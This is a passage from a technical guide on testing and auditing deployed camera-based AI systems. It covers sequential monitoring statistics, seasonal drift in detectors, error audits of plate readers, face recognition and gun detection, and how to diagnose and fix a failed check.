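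$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

This gives a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false warning and an 80% chance of detecting the fall (its power). Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 86 events, and a fall from 90% to 85% takes 316. If the 90% is an estimate from an earlier test of the same size, detecting the fall to 80% takes about 199 events in each test. A thorough first measurement therefore reduces the number of events needed in every later test.

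Testing a software update takes fewer events, because engineers can run both versions on the same recordings. Suppose the old version misses 20 of 200 recorded intrusions and the new one misses 30 of 200. If the versions were equally good, a difference this large would arise about 13% of the time on two separate sets of recordings. On the same recordings, the new version might miss 12 intrusions that the old one detected and detect 2 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

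### Testing every week without constant false warnings

Suppose the station runs a test with a 5% false-warning rate every week. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false warning in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} = 93\%$$

Adding each week's data to the earlier data doesn't solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a process with a known average and recalculated an ordinary confidence limit with a 10% error rate as data arrived. The limit was reliable if they checked it once at a fixed sample size, but when they checked it continuously, the share of runs with a false warning soon passed 10%.

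The engineers could use a stricter limit, such as 5% divided by 52, but each weekly test would then need about 177 events instead of 86 to detect a fall to 80%.

Sequential tests allow people to look at the data as often as they like. A simple version works like a bet. The station starts with a score of 1. After each staged intrusion, it multiplies the score by 2 if the algorithm missed the person and by 8/9 if it detected them. It gives a warning if the score reaches 20. If the true miss rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

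$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1$$

so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however long the test continues. Five misses in a row would trigger a warning at once. If recall fell to 80%, the warning would take about 75 events on average, and if it fell to 70%, about 26. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a general result of this kind, in which the expected delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

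Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a more general test that ignores declines within a stated tolerance. It works with a "risk", meaning the average of any error measure with a fixed range, such as the miss rate. The engineers first calculate an upper limit $U$ on the risk in the reference period. As new labels arrive, they keep recalculating a lower limit $L_t$ on the current risk, using a method that remains valid under continuous checking. They give a warning when

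$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerance. The chance of ever giving a false warning is at most the sum of the error rates chosen for the two limits. Labels may arrive late and in batches, which suits drivers' reports filed days after an event.

The test's sensitivity depends heavily on the reference measurement. With 20 misses in 200 reference events, a simple formula (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a $U$ of 19.6% for a 2.5% error rate. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the test couldn't give a warning until it was confident that recall had fallen below about 75%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter formulas that account for how much the errors vary, and they also allow a fixed limit instead of a comparison with the past. The station already has a fixed limit, because its claim allows a miss rate of at most 15%, which means recall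 of at least 85%. Even so, the betting method needs roughly 350 events to show that recall of 80% is below that limit, because the two values are so close.

In two image experiments, many visible changes were harmless. The first tested a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of several kinds of image damage, only moving the digit consistently triggered warnings, although it looked the least harmful to a person. In the second, which used small photographs, the software gave each image a set of possible labels, and a set counted as an error if it left out the correct label. Only the densest of three levels of fog consistently raised the error rate by more than 5 percentage points.

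The test for slow changes tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of good results can hide a recent decline. If the station's recall is 90% for 40 weeks and then drops to 70%, the average miss rate doesn't pass 15% until the 14th week after the drop. The simple bet has the same weakness, since months of good results shrink its score to almost nothing. One solution is to start a new test every week while the earlier ones continue, and give a warning when any of them reaches its limit. The guarantee then covers the average time before a false warning, which is at least 20 weeks if each test has a 5% error rate and at least 100 weeks if the rate is 1%.

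### Adding labels from another model

Human labels are scarce, but another model can label thousands of images cheaply, if less reliably. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of label. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \tilde{e}_j}_{\text{errors according to the model}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (e_i - \tilde{e}_i)}_{\text{correction from people}}$$

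where $e$ is 1 if the deployed algorithm is wrong according to a person, and $\tilde{e}$ is 1 if it is wrong according to the labelling model. For example, the station could use a large, slow model to check the algorithm that classifies rush-hour windows as crowded or not. Suppose the large model disagrees with the algorithm on 12% of 1,500 windows. People label another 100 windows and find 18 errors, but the large model finds only 11 errors in those 100. The corrected estimate is 12 + (18 − 11), or 19%.

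The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if both models fail in the same way, such as when umbrellas hide people's heads. A poor labelling model only makes the estimate less precise. Zhang and colleagues then apply the sequential test to these estimates, with the same kind of limit on false warnings. Their full method also adjusts how heavily it relies on the labelling model, using only earlier data to avoid biasing the estimate.

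The method requires no assumption about the labelling model's accuracy, but it requires people to label a random sample of the images the model labels. If staff choose the clearest windows, the correction will be wrong. The samples must also be independent, and frames taken a second apart are not. The method is of little use for intrusions, because most windows are empty and the overall error rate barely reflects recall. Staged intrusions can't solve this problem, because they aren't a random sample of ordinary video.

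In their main image experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to small photographs, using one human label and 15 labels from a larger network at each step. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their combined method gave a warning at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for human labels alone. A method with no human labels gave no warning during the experiment. The combined method cut the delay by a fifth and saved about 40 human labels, after using some 11,400 machine labels. The saving is modest, though machine labels may cost almost nothing. The experiment also allowed a 25% chance of a false warning, which many operators would find too high.

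A better labelling model gives an earlier warning. When Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model that answered questions, the warning came on average at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest. They also prove that the combined method isn't always faster. Adding machine labels widens the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the confidence limit, so the warning comes earlier only if the machine labels reduce random variation enough to compensate.

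### How quickly accuracy declines

Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) recorded a harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, with a fixed thermal camera over eight months for *Seasons in Drift*. They trained the detector YOLOv5 to find people, using 100 images from February. Its accuracy (mAP50) was 0.793 in January, fell to 0.486 in April, and was almost unchanged in August at 0.483. A re-testing schedule based on a steady monthly loss would not fit this pattern.

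*ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on more months from the same camera. The table gives results for detectors trained on images from February. The score is mean average precision averaged over stricter box-overlap requirements, so the values are lower than mAP50.

| Month | Basic YOLOv5 | Change from January | Winning entry | Change from January |
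| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 0.307 | – | 0.414 | – |
| March | 0.285 | −7% | 0.373 | −10% |
| April | 0.204 | −33% | 0.341 | −18% |
| May | 0.156 | −49% | 0.303 | −27% |
| June | 0.154 | −50% | 0.293 | −29% |
| July | 0.144 | −53% | 0.257 | −38% |
| August | 0.194 | −37% | 0.311 | −25% |
| September | 0.183 | −40% | 0.478 | +15% |

Suppose an operator tolerates a loss of up to a fifth of the January score. The basic detector passes in March and fails in April. Quarterly tests in January and April would catch the failure at once, but tests in March and June would leave the operator with a failing detector for about two months. The winning entry stays within the limit until May, so a better detector can allow more time between tests. The winning entry also scored higher in September than in January, which suggests that some months had harder scenes than others.

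These results measure the effect of seasons rather than age. Johansen and colleagues date the recordings from May 2020 to April 2021, which would make the August images older than the February training images. The results also come from one thermal camera, whose picture depends on temperature more directly than an ordinary camera's. Even for this camera, weather is an imperfect guide to accuracy. Nikolov and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.26 between temperature and YOLOv5's F1 score, which accounts for about 7% of the score's variation. Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues (2025), in *LTDv2*, have since released a larger thermal collection with weather data for each clip, so researchers can study these effects in more detail.

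Small models that run on or near the camera are a harder case. *Ekya* (Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues, 2022) periodically retrains such a model to keep up with distribution shift, using the same local computer that analyses the video. Microsoft Research's *Don’t let data drift derail edge compute machine learning models* says this avoids the bandwidth cost and privacy questions of sending video to the cloud.

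Retraining then competes with analysis for computing power. *Legilimens* (2025) found that Ekya worked well on a powerful server, but its median accuracy dropped by 22% when the server's computing power was capped and by 60% on a small device. Retraining also takes time, and *EdgeSync* (2024) notes that the outdated model keeps running until its replacement is ready. *DIALER* (2026) still treats drift as a cause of severe losses in small models, but looks for ways to improve accuracy on rare classes without retraining. Rare classes matter at the invented station, where all 300 cameras together record fewer than one intrusion an hour on average. A model retrained on the last hour of video could get better at recognising empty tracks but worse at recognising people.

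These studies show that a model that retrains itself needs an automatic check after every update, using recordings of staged intrusions that are kept out of its training data. None of them provides a re-testing schedule that a station could copy.

### Choosing a schedule

Testing too often wastes money, and testing too rarely leaves a fault undetected for longer. If a test costs $C$, harmful declines happen $\lambda$ times a day on average, and each day of undetected decline costs $h$, then testing every $T$ days has a daily cost of about

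$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

The second term assumes that declines start at random times and that the next test always finds them. The lowest cost is at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda h}}$$

Suppose a test with 86 staged intrusions costs the invented station €2,000, and recall falls from 90% to 80% twice a year. Each fall adds 2 missed intrusions a day. If the operator would pay €500 to avoid one missed intrusion, $h$ is €1,000 a day and the best interval between tests is 27 days. A test with 80% power fails to detect one fall in five, which raises the average delay from half an interval to three quarters of one and shortens the best interval to 22 days. The algorithm would then miss an average of about 33 extra intrusions before a test detected the fall, compared with about 137 if the station tested quarterly.

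The price of a missed intrusion and how often recall will fall are both guesses, but the best testing frequency is not very sensitive to either. In the simpler formula, testing half or twice as often as the ideal raises the total cost by only 25%. An operator who is unsure should test more often, because people at the station bear the consequences when a fall in recall is detected late.

Testing 86 events every 22 days is about 27 a week. Staging 25 every week uses slightly fewer events and allows a sequential test, which would detect a fall to 70% in about a week and a fall to 80% in about three. Known changes need extra tests because accuracy is most likely to drop then.

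| When | Labelled test at the invented station |
| --- | --- |
| Every week | 25 staged intrusions on different cameras, added to the sequential test |
| Start of a season, or the first fog or snow | 86 staged intrusions in the new conditions |
| Software update, including camera software | Old and new versions on the same 200 recordings before installation, then the weekly tests restart |
| Moved or replaced camera | 10 staged intrusions at that camera before staff rely on it |
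| New use, such as detecting abandoned bags | A new performance claim and a full site trial |

Ten detections out of ten at a moved camera show only that recall there is probably above 72%. Ten tests are still enough to reveal a detection zone drawn over the wrong part of the platform, which is the most likely fault after a move. If the station can't afford every test in the table, it should first reduce the number of weekly tests in months when little changes. The Danish results suggest that spring would be a bad time to reduce them.

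## Auditing alerts: number plates, faces and weapons

Staged tests need volunteers and time, but every system in daily use already records its alerts. In an alert audit, reviewers check which of those alerts were right. This measures precision at the actual site, with real events at their natural frequency, but it doesn't measure recall, because missed events produce no alert.

### Misread plates in Roseville

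An automatic number-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, turns each plate into text and checks it against a "hot list" of plates linked to stolen cars and serious crimes. Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts from their Flock Safety readers and counted 1,011 misreads (71%) and 416 correct matches, a precision of 29%.

Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong 7 Out Of 10*, which cites records obtained by Business Insider, dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024. They averaged about two a day. The 71% is a share of alerts, and the share of all plates that the cameras misread is certainly far lower. If the cameras read 50,000 plates a day (an invented figure), only about one read in 36,000 would be a misread that triggered an alert. Most misreads go unnoticed because the wrong number isn't on the hot list.

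Some misreads recurred. The software read a 9 on one innocent driver's plate as an 8 at least six times, according to Sims in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong 71%*. An audit should therefore count distinct vehicles as well as alerts. Flock's software also records a vehicle's make and colour, so comparing these with the stolen car's description might prevent some of the repeated false alerts.

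A misread can also prevent an alert, as when the software reads an 8 on a stolen car's plate as a 9. Roseville's supervisors complained in emails about missed reads, Carscoops reports, and a Flock product manager said the company was working on a tool to detect missed vehicles. The police could cheaply estimate the number of missed reads by comparing their patrol cars' location records with the cameras' reads, since they know every patrol car's plate.

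As the department says, the 71% misread rate applies only to alerts, not to manual searches, in which officers look up where a vehicle has been. But searches rely on the same plate readings, so a misread can make a search miss the right car or place the wrong one at the scene. The department has published no error rate for searches.

Flock blames the set-up, saying that Roseville used older hardware and asked for cameras that face the rear of vehicles, mounted higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends. Roseville chose the rear view to avoid recording drivers' faces. This view can't be very unusual, because Flock's 500 camera locations in San Diego also record rear plates, according to the City of San Diego (2025). Height, distance and old hardware are more convincing explanations, since each can reduce the detail of the plate in the image. Mounting one camera to Flock's specification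 beside an existing one for a month would test Flock's explanation, but neither side appears to have published such a comparison.

The police say none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the plate on the hot list and asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the vehicle. Officers then have to find the car, read its plate themselves and confirm it with the dispatcher before they stop anyone. Sims says California doesn't require such a check.

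The check suits this kind of error because two alerts a day leave plenty of time for it, and a person can usually tell an 8 from a 9 on the car itself. But the figure of zero comes from the police, and it doesn't count any correct alerts that the dispatchers wrongly dismissed.

### Correct reads of out-of-date records in Los Angeles

A plate reader can read a plate correctly and still send police after an innocent driver. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers alerts from August and September 2025. For 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the plate matched, then found that the vehicle was not stolen. Alerts led police to 337 stolen vehicles in those two months, so there was roughly one mistaken record for every two recoveries.

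A better camera would not have prevented any of these 161 errors. The Inspector General says a plate can stay on a hot list after the owner has got the car back. Entries in California's state database remain until the agency that made them removes them, and those in the county sheriff's list do not expire automatically. The city police's own manual entries expire after three days. In its reply to the review, quoted in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, the police department attributes such cases to late updates by other agencies or owners.

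The headline overstates the evidence. The Inspector General does not say that officers stopped all 161 vehicles, and some of the "subsequent investigations" may have been only database checks. Stops can still be dangerous, because officers often treat a stolen-car alert as high-risk, calling for backup and ordering people out of the car. Of the 68 stops that ended in an arrest, officers treated 46 this way.

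The records are too poor to support many further conclusions. The in-car system raised about 50,180 alerts, but these came from only 5,911 different plates, because several police cars often scanned the same vehicle. For 4,575, the recorded outcome was "no action taken", which is also the software's default if an officer selects nothing. In another 1,182 cases, the recorded action didn't match what had happened. That leaves 154 of the 5,911, fewer than the 161 vehicles that turned out not to be stolen, so the categories must overlap or be based on different counts.

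Neither city measured the total error in its alerts. Roseville counted misreads but did not say how many of its 416 correct matches were vehicles police still wanted. Los Angeles counted out-of-date records but published no misread rate.

| Error | Can a person see it in the photograph? | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software misreads the plate | Usually | Better camera position or software, and a look at the physical plate |
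| The hot list is out of date | No | Expiry dates, and a call to the agency that listed the plate |
| The camera misses the vehicle or misreads a wanted plate | There is no alert to check | Test drives with known plates |

Los Angeles police let their agreement with Flock expire after the review, partly because of concerns about data sharing. But the 161 alerts came from in-car cameras made by another supplier, Axon, and changing suppliers won't remove outdated plates from the hot list.

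### Measuring recall for face recognition

Live facial recognition compares each face that passes a camera with a watchlist of photographs and raises an alert if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. Measuring its recall requires adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the camera.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) did this in 2022 by mixing 401 volunteers into the crowds at five police operations in London and Cardiff. The volunteers were mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets, and a barcode scan recorded each of their roughly 4,000 passes. Engineers later replayed the video against a watchlist of the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 custody photographs. To count false alarms, they replayed the video without the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, so any match to a volunteer was wrong.

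*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NEC's NeoFace, the software that the Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police used at the time. Recall was 89% at the default threshold of 0.60. With a watchlist of 10,000, the expected false-alarm rate was about 1 in 6,000 passers-by. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (National Physical Laboratory, 2026) used the same recordings to test another supplier's software, and recall was again 89% at a threshold used in some operations.

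In Mansfield's results, crowds lowered recall from 91% when no more than 70 people a minute walked towards the camera to 85% when more did. On the busiest day, recall was 91% for volunteers taller than 170 centimetres and 77% for shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. If a police force deploys in a busy street and reports only a single recall figure, its report won't show these differences.

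In Cardiff, the cameras failed in extreme heat and staff quickly installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. Mansfield found that recall was significantly lower on video from the replacement, which showed smaller faces at less frontal angles. Changing the software's settings to accept such faces restored recall. Officers working that day would have noticed at most a shortage of alerts, which could equally mean that nobody on the watchlist had passed by.

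The 89% recall is probably higher than police would get in ordinary use. Every recording day was bright and sunny. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video, whereas a wanted person's custody photograph may be years old. Testers also told volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. The comparison between settings is just as useful despite these conditions, but the test did not measure recall on dark, wet evenings.

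### Why false alarms look rare in one report and common in another

The Metropolitan Police ran a live facial recognition pilot in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, with cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture. More than 470,000 people walked past, and police made 173 arrests and recorded one false alarm, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got a single alert, which was false. The group campaigns against the technology and called the trial a failure.

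| Operation | People scanned | Correct alerts | False alarms | False alarms per person | Share of alerts that were false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Met, Croydon | 470,000 | At least 173, if each arrest followed its own alert | 1 | 1 in 470,000 | At most 0.6% |
| British Transport Police | 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

The false-alarm rates per person are practically the same, especially as each is based on one event. The share of alerts that were false depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. If $s$ is the share of passers-by who are on it, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate per person, then

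$$\text{share of alerts that are false} = \frac{(1-s)f}{(1-s)f + sr}$$

When $s$ is zero, every alert is false however good the software is. The result at the stations could mean that nobody on the watchlist came by, or that some did and the software missed them. Adding a few volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras could have helped to settle this in an afternoon.

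A commuter who isn't wanted by the police should care about false alarms per person, which give the chance of a mistaken stop on one trip. An officer deciding whether to approach someone needs to know what share of alerts are right. Publishing only one of these rates can mislead, whether a force chooses the rate per face to make itself look better or a critic chooses the share of alerts to make the software look worse. Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* cites the Met's annual report of September 2025, which lists 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. Police approached six people because of those ten and arrested none of them.

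The Croydon result is also much better than NPL's rate of 1 in 6,000, which would have produced about 78 false alarms among 470,000 people. A smaller watchlist or a higher threshold could explain the difference. At a threshold of 0.64, Mansfield found no false alarms, but recall was only 79%. If recall in Croydon was between 79% and 89%, the cameras missed 21 to 46 people on the watchlist for every 173 they recognised. The police figures aren't enough to check this estimate.

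### Threshold, watchlist and demographic group

A longer watchlist gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it. If the chance of falsely matching any one photograph is $p$, the chance of a false alarm with $N$ photographs is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx Np$$

as long as the result is small. In NPL's test of Corsight's software at a threshold of 55, 0.17% of passes caused a false alarm against 180,000 photographs, so $p$ was about 1 in 100 million. A watchlist of 18,000 would cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth, with almost no effect on recall.

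The threshold affects both, and its effect differs between groups. The table shows NPL's results scaled to a watchlist of 18,000. Corsight's scores use a different scale from NEC's.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarms, all volunteers | False alarms, Black volunteers | False alarms, white volunteers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 280 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 580 | None |
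| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1,900 | None |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,600 | None |
| 63 | 83% | None | None | None |

Black women had the highest rate of false alerts, 1 in 375 at a threshold of 50. NPL judged that setting inequitable because British police guidance suggests staying below 1 in 1,000. With a smaller watchlist of 1,800, the rate for Black women falls to about 1 in 3,700, and NPL judged the same threshold equitable. There would be fewer mistaken stops, but Black women would still bear a disproportionate share of them.

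NPL also calls the software equitable at 55 and 60, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, since at 55 there were only seven false alarms, from three volunteers. The published averages imply that one Black woman caused about five of them, and the test is too small to show whether she was an unusual case or one of many. Mansfield found the same tendency in NEC's software at low thresholds, but with the same volunteers, so the two results aren't independent.

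Black women had the lowest recall with NEC's software (83%) and white men had the lowest with Corsight's (86%), though neither difference was significant. This variation between products supports a remark by Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Biometric Update reports that he told a parliamentary committee that NPL's earlier tests were "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

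Raising the threshold can reduce bias, but police may not accept the loss of leads. British forces also search photographs of unknown people against the Police National Database, using software from a third supplier, Cognitec. When NPL tested the software, the false-alarm rate at one setting was 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects, according to DIGIT. Police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month, as Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports.

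Nobody appears to have published how many of the lost matches identified the right person. Without that number, the forces' complaint is hard to judge, because a search that returns only wrong faces also counts as a potential match. Checking a few hundred of the lost matches against solved cases would have given a rough answer. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant variation between groups.

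### Rite Aid and the duty to test

Shops use face recognition too, usually with less outside scrutiny than the police. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used the technology between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other offences. According to Eurasia Review, staff allegedly stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

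The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before deploying it or monitor how often it was wrong afterwards. It also alleged that the company put poor-quality images on its watchlist and didn't properly train staff to expect false matches. According to the complaint, the software produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid said that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores.

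The settlement order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. For any similar biometric system after that, the company would have had to test accuracy before deployment and regularly afterwards, and stop using the system if it couldn't control the risks to customers. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so it never had to put these requirements into practice. The order doesn't bind other companies, but it shows that the FTC was willing to treat a failure to test as part of an unfair business practice, even though no US federal law sets a minimum accuracy for face recognition in shops.

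### Weapon detection in two schools

Guns in schools are far rarer than intrusions at the invented station, so precision is likely to be even lower. Suppose a school district's cameras capture one visible gun a year and the software raises one false alarm a week. Even if the software catches the gun, only 1 in 53 alerts is correct, a precision of about 2%.

On 22 January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot a 16-year-old girl dead in the cafeteria and then killed himself. The school's cameras ran gun-detection software made by Omnilert, which did not raise an alert for his gun. A spokesman for the school district said the gun had not been close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun had not been visible to the cameras and denied that the software had failed to recognise it.

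These explanations have different consequences for a buyer. If the gun was too far away, closer cameras or longer lenses would help, since a 20-centimetre pistol covers only about 12 pixels at 20 metres on the station camera described earlier. Better image quality would not help if the gun was hidden from every camera. Someone with the footage could check whether the gun appears in any frame, and how large it is. Either way, the students had no warning, so a school should count such an event as a miss by the whole system even if the supplier doesn't count it as a miss by the algorithm.

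According to the district, the software did raise an alert when police officers arrived with their own guns. An audit that checked only that day's alerts might therefore have found nothing wrong.

On 20 October 2025, the same company's software raised an alert outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after mistaking a student's crisp packet for a weapon. This was a simple vision error, like that of the Cannes system that mistook bag straps for weapons. The school district's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police ordered the 16-year-old to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him.

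Omnilert expressed regret but said that the system had worked as intended, because it sent people an image of what looked like a gun for rapid verification. This describes the product's design accurately, but by the same reasoning no false alarm that reaches a reviewer would count as a failure, and the buyer would have no reason to ask how many there are. Anyone making a performance claim should count the alert as a false alarm and the police response as a separate failure of the alert procedure.

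### What a human check can and can't correct

Roseville's check works because the person can see the physical plate, while the software has only an image. A reviewer who just looks at the same image again has less to go on. If a packet looks like a gun in the picture, it may look like one to the reviewer too. A photograph can't show that a record is out of date, so the officer has to call somebody who knows where the car is.

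The checker also needs the power to stop the response to an alert. In Baltimore County, safety staff rejected the alert, but the principal still acted on it. Eurasia Review proposes a test for systems that track people between cameras, which would also suit weapon alerts. A reviewer rejects a plausible but mistaken result, and the system passes only if the correction reaches every alert, report and record that used that result. A school could warn the police, stage an alert, cancel it, and check that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation.

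To measure the confirmation rates used in the impact assessment, an auditor can mix known false alarms with real alerts. Counting wrongful stops isn't enough, because a low number may only mean that there were few false alarms to check. NPL's tests left out operators. The Croydon pilot included them but had only one false alarm, which is too few to judge their performance. In that case, officers spoke to the person before recognising the mistake.

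### Who audits, and with what access

| Who examined the system | What they could use | What they lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roseville police | Their own alerts and plate images | A count of missed vehicles |
| Los Angeles Inspector General | Two months of in-car alerts, and body-camera video of stops that ended in arrest | Outcomes of alerts from roof-mounted cameras, and reliable records of stops |
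| National Physical Laboratory | The software, video of known volunteers and custody photographs | The crowd's identities and officers' decisions |
| Independent product testers at IPVM | Products they can buy | Flock's cameras |

Laboratory access gives the best measurements, but police bodies commissioned NPL's tests and supplied the recordings. An independent tester can choose its own conditions if it can get the product. IPVM, which tests security equipment, says it repeatedly offered to buy Flock's products at full price over two years and that Flock blocked the purchases. A buyer can make access and the right to publish results conditions of the contract.

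Regulators depend on others to tell them about problems. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the UK data protection regulator learned of the bias in the Police National Database search only the week before its statement of 5 December, although it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Regular contact is a poor substitute for a duty to send the regulator every test report.

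Many official audits don't check accuracy. Roseville's internal affairs unit audits user accounts, searches and hot-list entries every 60 days to find misuse. Los Angeles police policy calls for periodic audits of access to plate data, but the department's audit division has issued only one report, in 2022. Seattle's arrangement is stronger because city law requires a yearly review by an inspector general, but the Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2023) assesses compliance with the city's surveillance rules.

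Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, proposes an independent body that would log every output leaving a city's camera system, backed by unannounced audits. The body would see only the operator's declared purpose, not the footage (Zorz, 2026, *Who watches the AI watching your street?*). This protects privacy and may deter misuse, but the body couldn't detect a misread plate. An accuracy auditor has to see images, including some that produced no alert.

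Privacy rules can make auditing difficult. Roseville deletes its plate data after 60 days, and the Met deletes each watchlist immediately after the operation. Both limits protect people who have done nothing wrong, but an auditor who arrives a year later can't check old readings or rerun a Croydon video against the same faces. A workable compromise is to let the auditor take a small random sample before deletion and hold it securely for a fixed period. The auditor can keep the threshold, software version and watchlist size permanently, since these identify nobody.

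## Acting on a failed check

Suppose the example station stages 86 intrusions at the start of winter and the algorithm detects 69 of them, or 80%, when the performance claim requires 85%. With so few events, true recall could be anywhere from 71% to 87%. Repeating the test is reasonable if staff add the new results to the old ones, but not if a pass cancels the earlier failure. If a pass requires at least 22 detections out of 25, an algorithm with a true recall of 80% has a 23% chance of passing one test, but a 66% chance of passing at least one of four.

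The station should add patrols while engineers look for the cause. Before any repair, staff should save the footage of the missed events, the settings and the software version. A technician who straightens a camera before saving an image from it destroys the best evidence of what went wrong.

### Finding the cause

Replaying old footage can quickly narrow down the cause. The station has 200 recordings of staged intrusions and a record of which ones the algorithm previously detected. If the current system does worse on them, the likely cause is an update or a changed setting. If it does as well as before, the cause is more likely to be in the cameras, the network or the scene. Engineers can then check how the detector handled each person it missed.

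| What staff find | Likely cause | First thing to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The view no longer matches the stored picture | Someone moved the camera | Straighten it and redraw the zone |
| The detector drew a box around the person, but no alert followed | Site set-up | Check the zone, threshold and delay |
| The picture is clear, but the detector drew no box | Model | Retrain or replace it |
| The software read the plate correctly, but the car isn't stolen | Database | Correct the record |
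| The alert is correct, but staff have no use for it | Changed use | Rewrite the performance claim |

Suppose the algorithm missed all eight intrusions at four cameras that contractors had knocked out of position, but detected 69 of 78 (88%) at the other cameras. Leaving out the worst cameras always raises the detection rate, so the engineers need separate evidence that these four moved, and they have to retest them after the repair. Retraining the model would not have helped at these four cameras, because their detection zones covered the wrong part of the platform.

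### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair or move the camera | A technician's visit and new tests at that camera | The picture was already good enough |
| Change zones or thresholds | Little money, but often more misses or more false alarms | Real events and false alarms get similar scores |
| Narrow the operating conditions | Patrols whenever the system is off | Nobody notices that conditions have changed |
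| Add a sensor | Equipment and maintenance at each location | Both sensors miss the same people |
| Add a human check | Staff time and a slower response | The problem is misses, which give staff nothing to check |
| Retrain on local data | Labelled footage and a full re-test | The new footage leaves out the people the model misses |
| Adapt the model automatically | Computing power and constant checks | Nearly all the images are of one kind |
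| Suspend or withdraw | All the correct alerts | Staff have no other way to detect the event |

Operators often try the threshold first because changing it takes minutes. On a rainy day the invented station gets 259 false alarms, above its limit of 72. Suppose a higher threshold cuts them to 52 but lowers recall from 90% to 75%. Precision rises from 6.5% to 22%, and misses rise from two to five a day. The station now meets its limit on false alarms but fails its recall requirement.

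Raising the threshold only on the cameras where rain causes trouble leads to fewer missed intrusions than raising it across the whole station. Suppose 50 unroofed cameras produce 237 of the 259 false alarms and cover 5 of the 20 daily intrusions. The table is based on the assumption that the higher threshold has the same effect on these cameras as on the whole station.

| Threshold on a rainy day (invented) | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision | Misses | Staff time |
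| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 18 | 259 | 6.5% | 2 | 9.2 hours |
| Higher on all cameras | 15 | 52 | 22% | 5 | 2.2 hours |
| Higher on the 50 uncovered cameras | 17.25 | 69 | 20% | 2.75 | 2.9 hours |

The last option meets both limits, with an overall recall of 86%. But recall at the uncovered cameras is still only 75%, so the station should put its patrols there.

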